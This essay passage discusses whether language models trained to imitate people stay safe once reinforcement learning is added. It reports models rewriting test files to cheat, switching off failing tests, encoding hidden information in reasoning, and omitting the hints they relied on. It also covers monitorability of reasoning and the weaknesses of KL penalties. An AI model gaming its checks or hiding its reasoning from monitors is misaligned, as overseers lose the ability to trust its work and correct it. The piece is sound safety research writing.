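These totals don't measure learning on its own. A system with a constant 75% chance of passing each level it reaches would complete all five in about 24% of tasks and pass about 46% of levels overall, very close to the actual result. The best system might therefore have learned nothing, or just enough to keep up as the work got harder. Letting systems see what they got wrong and try again raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points, but some of that gain may come from having a second attempt.

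*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that current agents can't reliably improve from experience over long deployments, partly because relevant material becomes harder to find as the record grows. It recommends managing memory better while leaving the underlying model unchanged. If Byrnes is right, this will help a system remember facts about a project but won't let it master a new field.

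### Changing the weights

The alternative is to keep training the model while it is in use. The classic problem was catastrophic interference, in which training on a new task ruins performance on old ones. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that size and broad initial training have greatly reduced it. Larger models forget less, and much of what they seem to forget is easy to recover. Models still struggle to build on earlier learning. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, but language models learn new fields less efficiently than their enormous training would suggest.

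Some developers already retrain their models while people are using them. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, has updated its model by reinforcement learning on users' sessions as often as every five hours. An imitator's developer could do the same and restore much of the missing capability, but Byrnes argues that this gives up the reason for imitating. Suppose a program learns Pac-Man by imitating players who are always kind to the ghosts, and its developer then trains it further by reinforcement learning on the score. It will soon stop being kind to the ghosts, because nothing in the second stage rewards kindness.

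Continued learning also makes a system harder to test before release. Byrnes pointed out that nobody can know how good such a system will be at hacking until it has spent a long time studying the subject.

Wyeth wanted a system whose only objective is to imitate people over longer periods, and which learns because people learn. In the 2026 discussion, he explained that imitation could adjust a good learning algorithm until it learns as a person does. Byrnes agreed that this could work in principle if the developer already had a family of learning algorithms that included the human one. He then asked why anyone would need the rest of Wyeth's plan, since a million fast copies of Joe could work on AI safety directly. Wyeth doubted that a copy would stay faithful for a thousand years, longer than any person has lived, and he expected such copies to cost much more than other AI of similar ability.

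*What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes a more practical method, context distillation, as one of several partial remedies. The model answers questions with its notes in the context window, and is then trained to give the same answers without them. The training objective is the same as in imitative amplification, except that the model imitates its old self with notes instead of a human with copies of the model.

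Context distillation might get around the limit in the linear algebra example. Once training has stored knowledge of matrices in the weights, the next set of notes only has to explain eigenvectors. The method needs no score, so it avoids the Pac-Man problem in its simplest form. But if the developer keeps only the answers that pass a test, the test serves as a score. And if the notes are wrong, training makes the mistake permanent, which is a danger for models that fail to correct early errors, as those in Asawa and colleagues' benchmark did.

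Byrnes would count such a system as a true continual learner, but he doesn't believe that language models could use it on their own to develop useful new concepts. Wyeth shares Byrnes's doubts about learning from context alone, but has found that they made his own predictions worse. He now leans towards betting that occasional retraining of this kind will be enough.

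## What remains of the safety argument after reinforcement learning

The argument that imitators are safe depends on their being trained to copy people. Reasoning models begin as imitators, but reinforcement learning then scores them on something else, so the argument no longer applies directly. It might still apply in part if they keep the habits they learned from people.

Soon after OpenAI released o1, a participant in an online discussion claimed that the new training basically did away with safety arguments that relied on imitation. Another participant thought this went too far, because a base model already solves problems in ways that people can follow, and reward then favours whichever combinations of those methods produce correct answers. Training on reward alone would not favour human methods over others.

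For example, a model that has read mathematics textbooks will probably count the divisors of 360 by factoring it into 2³ × 3² × 5 and multiplying 4 × 3 × 2. Reinforcement learning makes it use this method more reliably. A system that had never seen human mathematics might reach 24 by a procedure that nobody recognizes.

This reply is plausible but hard to test, because a language model that started from random outputs would almost never earn a reward. Go provides a partial comparison. The original AlphaGo learned from human games before self-play, and it still played the baffling move 37 against Lee Sedol. A system that starts from human behaviour can therefore still depart from it.

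Other participants thought the answer depended on how deeply reinforcement learning changes a network. If it mostly makes existing skills more reliable, developers might be able to freeze the network's inner layers before the reward stage without losing much performance, and then study those layers knowing they won't change. The experiment in which a trained model supplied only 4% of the tokens in a solution suggests that reinforcement learning changes few of a model's decisions, but those few can matter a great deal for safety. For example, a model repairing a program might write exactly what a human programmer would, except for one line that switches off a failing test.

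Any inherited protection may also weaken as reward training increases. Byrnes expects that if a system kept learning from some measure of success, the human text it started from would eventually have almost no influence on it. But a commenter thought it more likely than not that developers could preserve a model's good character by training for it repeatedly along the way. Byrnes replied that such training works because the model still associates words like "honest" with honest behaviour, as human text does, and that this association could fade too.

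### Brandes's warning

In *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, published in late 2024, Nadav Brandes argued against training AI systems by rewarding results. He considered pure language models relatively safe because they learn to mimic human-written text, which puts little pressure on them to exceed human-level intelligence. He argued that they also have no reason to deceive anyone strategically, since their training doesn't teach them to plan ahead.

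Brandes accepted reinforcement learning that makes a model more helpful without making it much more capable, as well as software that calls a language model many times to work through a problem. He objected to "open-ended" reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving hard problems by any means. This training directly rewards planning, and human ability is no longer a natural stopping point. It also makes the model's written reasoning less trustworthy, because the model is rewarded for its final answer and may learn to write steps that look logical but encode hidden information.

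One commenter agreed about the danger but saw almost no chance that developers would stop at pure language models. He also thought that rewarding correct answers to questions was less dangerous than rewarding a system for achieving things in the world. Brandes accepted the distinction but expected training on real-world results to become common soon.

Another critic argued that reasoning models are easier to oversee than models that answer directly. Suppose a developer wants a model that can find the remainder when 6 + 2 is divided by 5, and solve similar problems. A large model might learn to answer "3" directly, without showing how it got there. A small model might be able to answer only after reinforcement learning has taught it to write out the steps. Since the small model needs the steps to solve the problem, they probably show how it works. The developer can test this by inserting a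 mistake into the steps and seeing whether the answer changes, or by rewording the steps to remove any hidden code.

Brandes replied that a pure language model can also write out its reasoning steps. The critic doubted that such a model would ever be good at long chains of reasoning, and expected developers who gave up training with reward to build larger, more opaque models instead.

Much of their disagreement came from making different comparisons. The critic conceded that reinforcement learning makes any given base model riskier. He preferred reasoning models only when comparing systems of equal ability, because a reasoning model does more of its work in words. Brandes thought developers shouldn't hold ability constant in this comparison, since their first priority should be to avoid dangerous levels of it. He accepted that systems trained without open-ended reward would probably be much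 weaker, and he welcomed this because he wanted progress to slow down. His argument is therefore a reason to stop competing, and it leaves unanswered the objection that imitators can't compete.

### Does the reasoning stay readable?

The critic's case depends on models continuing to reason in words that people understand. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was an early sign that they might not, because its reasoning was often repetitive and mixed several languages. To make R1's reasoning more readable, DeepSeek first trained the model on clear examples and then penalized it for switching languages.

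On a set of science questions, OpenAI's o3 used the word "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as it appears on ordinary web pages, and it sometimes repeated such words in long, meaningless loops. In a 2026 discussion, a researcher who had studied the model said that the loops came almost entirely from safety training that OpenAI applied after reinforcement learning. But he said that some words had already acquired new meanings during reinforcement learning, and that this happens unless developers take steps to prevent it.

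Others in the discussion considered o3 an exception. They had read reasoning from many other models, including some that were more capable than o3 and probably trained with more reinforcement learning, and found it much closer to ordinary English. The researcher answered that those models' developers might have trained the reasoning to look readable without disclosing it. This is possible, but one of his opponents pointed out that it makes his claim very hard to test, because he could count strange reasoning as support and attribute any normal reasoning to undisclosed training.

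In at least one published case, reinforcement learning didn't make a model's reasoning less readable. *R³* (2026) trained a model to reason in English before giving instructions to a robot, and compared its reasoning at three stages on the same 30 scenes. The base model followed the intended format in 19 scenes and sometimes rambled. After an intermediate stage, it followed the format in all 30, but its reasoning was terse. Reinforcement learning then made the reasoning somewhat longer and more deliberate, and the format stayed correct in every scene. However, 30 scenes is a small sample, and a fixed template leaves little room for the reasoning to drift.

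Readable reasoning can still mislead an overseer. *TRACE* (2026) cites evidence that when reasoning models use a hint, they mention it less than half the time. For example, if a model picks C because a note attached to a test question says the answer is C, its explanation will usually leave out the note. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) argues that rewarding correct answers isn't enough to make a model write reasoning that others can check or that affects its answer. In its experiments, imitating worked examples made the reasoning more concrete, with more explicit calculations.

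A developer could reward a model for reasoning that looks honest, but this might only teach the model to leave out whatever the overseer dislikes. Brandes's critic preferred to leave the reasoning alone and have a separate model turn it into a suitable answer for the user. The reasoning might then contain unpleasant material, but the model would have less incentive to hide it.

### What OpenAI reported about Astra

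OpenAI has relied heavily on reading its models' reasoning. Gizmodo reports that several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this a valuable but "fragile" way to oversee AI agents. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said it had seen no evidence of messages hidden inside ordinary-looking reasoning, but that it needed ways to check a model's alignment that didn't depend on reading its reasoning.

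This weakens the argument that reasoning models make up for the risks of training on reward by writing out their reasoning where people can read it. But it doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the decline. Astra also uses a looped transformer, a network that passes information through some of the same layers repeatedly and can therefore do more computation before it writes anything. If this architecture is responsible, a model trained to imitate humans and built the same way would have the same problem. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about the design's effect on Astra than that other companies might extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning open to monitoring.

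OpenAI also reported that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. Some of that drop could reflect the monitoring problem, if the flags depended partly on what the model wrote in its reasoning. But Astra also did better on separate tests of whether it respected security boundaries and stayed within the scope of its task.

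OpenAI credits the improvement to changes throughout training, from the initial mix of text to the grading in reinforcement learning. The text a model first imitates may therefore still influence its behaviour after a great deal of reinforcement learning. However, OpenAI doesn't say how much each change contributed, so the improvement could have come mostly from better grading.

### The penalty for leaving the base model

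Developers can also try to preserve the imitator's behaviour by penalizing the model for moving away from it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual formula, in which training maximizes

reward − λ · KL(trained model || base model).

The KL divergence is the same measure of distance that favoured the useless block-stacking robot, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the base model gives a certain answer once in a thousand attempts and the trained model always gives it, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. With λ at 0.1, the penalty for the switch is 0.69 points of reward, so the switch is worthwhile only if the new answer scores at least that much more than the old ones.

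The right strength is hard to choose. The base model from the earlier example gives an excellent answer, which scores 9, 1% of the time. Once in a million times, it gives an answer that exploits a flaw in the rating and scores 10. Its other answers score 5. The policy that maximizes the formula multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by e^(score / λ), then rescales the results to add up to 1. With λ at 0.5, the trained model gives an excellent answer 97% of the time and exploits the flaw 0.07% of the time. With λ at 0.1, it exploits the flaw 69% of the time.

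Cohen and colleagues identified a more basic problem. The penalty measures distance from the base model, not from people. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the base model is uncertain about this and gives the action a 1% probability. A trained model that also takes it 1% of the time isn't penalized for doing so, although its divergence from people is infinite. Imitation training limits KL(human || base model), but this doesn't limit how far the trained model can be from the human.

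An ideal imitator would provably have this problem too. Such an imitator considers every rule a computer could follow for predicting people, and gives more weight to shorter rules. One rule describes how people normally behave. Another describes the same behaviour until the first time it snows in July, after which people do whatever maximizes the reward. If it has never snowed in July, the records fit both rules equally well, so the imitator can't rule out the second rule and can only give it less weight for being longer.

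If the extra part of the rule takes 100 bits to write down, the rule that includes it has at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the ordinary rule. A trained model that starts maximizing reward only when it snows in July therefore incurs a total penalty of at most 100 bits, or about 69 nats, however long it runs. Spread over a million tokens, that penalty is at most about 0.00007 nats per token, which would look negligible to a developer who tracks the average.

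More data helps very slowly, because there is nearly always some simple event that hasn't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral, a base model. One copy of Mixtral played a student in a written conversation, and they trained an agent built on Mixtral to play the teacher. The agent received more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. They limited the agent's total divergence from Mixtral to either 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation, and built the limit into the network so that the agent couldn't exceed it.

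With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the rating program scored each empty reply as neutral, worth half a point. The agent used much of its budget to start the silence and very little to continue it. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit more empty replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it moved towards the same behaviour but couldn't always manage it.

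With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base model would do in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep silent after a student said "I didn't want to bother you." The agent had therefore stayed close to the imitator while moving far from the people it imitated. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 preferred the base model's teacher to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

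Silence is a harmless failure, and the experiment doesn't show that a model would seize control of its reward. Silence was also an easy pattern for the base model to continue, whereas the theorem is about strategies that are simple because they maximize reward. But the experiment supports the most important point here, that a tight penalty can allow behaviour nobody would expect from a human.

Cohen and colleagues propose starting from a more cautious imitator, which considers every plausible rule for human behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those rules assigns. If three rules give an action probabilities of 20%, 5% and zero, the imitator gives it zero, and the trained model cannot take it under any finite penalty budget. When the rules disagree too much for the imitator to act, it asks a person for help. In theory, this keeps the trained model at least as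 close to people as the budget requires. But nobody knows how to build such an imitator efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues expect it to limit how far a system can surpass people. They aim for "decently-superhuman" systems, which might still lose to an unrestricted optimizer.

### Rewarding the model for looking human

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) compared the ordinary penalty with a different way of preserving imitation. They trained a second model, called a discriminator, to distinguish the trained model's answers from demonstrations. A correct answer received a reward equal to the discriminator's estimate of the chance that the answer was a demonstration, and a wrong answer received no reward.

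In one experiment by Damani and colleagues, a model had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, then return its solution along with an unchanged file of tests. The reward came from running the solution on the returned tests, so the model could cheat by rewriting them. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it cheated more than 96% of the time, whether training used no penalty or either of two strengths of the usual penalty. With the discriminator, it cheated 1% of the time, and the share of problems it really solved rose from 20% to 60%.

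The demonstrations in that test came from o4-mini, another reasoning model, and a tenth of them involved cheating. The result therefore shows that staying close to mostly honest examples can prevent cheating, but not that staying close to human behavior does. A test on repairing programs used human repairs. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to rewrite whole functions, despite instructions not to. With the discriminator, the model's changes stayed about as small as a human programmer's, and its accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about as much as with ordinary reinforcement learning.

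This is encouraging for competitiveness, because the model kept a human way of working and lost almost no accuracy. But the discriminator judged only the final code, not the reasoning behind it, and all the models were small. A stronger model might also learn to fool the discriminator. Damani and colleagues don't claim that their method will always prevent cheating.

### Reward and human reaction times

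Reinforcement learning doesn't make a model less like people in every respect. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared the length of 14 models' reasoning with the time people took on the same problems. The six tasks included arithmetic, formal logic and everyday judgements about causes. A model that divides its effort as people do should write more on the problems that take people longer.

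| Models | Average correlation with human times | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 | 95.9% |
| Six instruction-tuned models | 0.53 | 85.7% |
| Six matching models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 | 0.34 | 90.0% |

DeepSeek-R1, which learned its reasoning largely from reward, was the most human-like. The models that imitated its solutions were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts but much less human-like. They used about 2.4 times as many tokens per correct answer, and Hu and colleagues suggest that they had learned to write at length but not when it helps. Reinforcement learning keeps long reasoning only where it leads to correct answers, whereas imitation gives every token equal weight, including filler.

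Hu and colleagues conclude that human-like effort comes from reinforcement rather than imitation. Their data don't fully support this. They tested only one teacher trained with reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1, which had also trained on readable examples, and its lead over DeepSeek-V3 was small. The six students copied an AI system, so the comparison is weak evidence about models that copy people.

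The result challenges the simple view that imitation always makes a model more human and reward always makes it less so. But it provides almost no evidence about safety, because a model and a person can both take longer on harder problems and still differ in what they do with the solutions.

### Further from use, or no longer relevant?

Reasoning models have made the objection that imitators can't compete with systems that optimize freely more pressing. This could mean that pure imitators are now less likely to be used, or that the argument for their safety no longer applies to the systems people use.

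Pure imitators are further from use now that the leading systems all rely on reward, and even Brandes expected competition to push more developers towards reward. But Damani and colleagues' results suggest that imitation can remain part of the training without much loss of capability. A developer can combine copying people with maximizing a score, and the resulting system might compete where a pure imitator couldn't.

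The evidence that the safety argument no longer describes current systems is stronger, because it doesn't depend on how capable an imitator could become. Cohen and Hutter's argument relies on imitation training making terrible copies of people unlikely. Reinforcement learning penalizes a model for being a terrible copy only if the developer adds a penalty, and Cohen and colleagues' theorem shows that this penalty can be small even for behaviour no human would ever show.

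The model may still be safe, but a developer needs other evidence to show it. OpenAI's case for Astra relies on behavioural tests, monitoring and security measures, not on Astra having begun by predicting human text. To show that imitation still provides some protection, a developer could put a large model in situations where inhuman behaviour brings more reward, as Cohen and colleagues did with the silent teacher, and measure how often it behaves that way as the amount of reinforcement learning increases.
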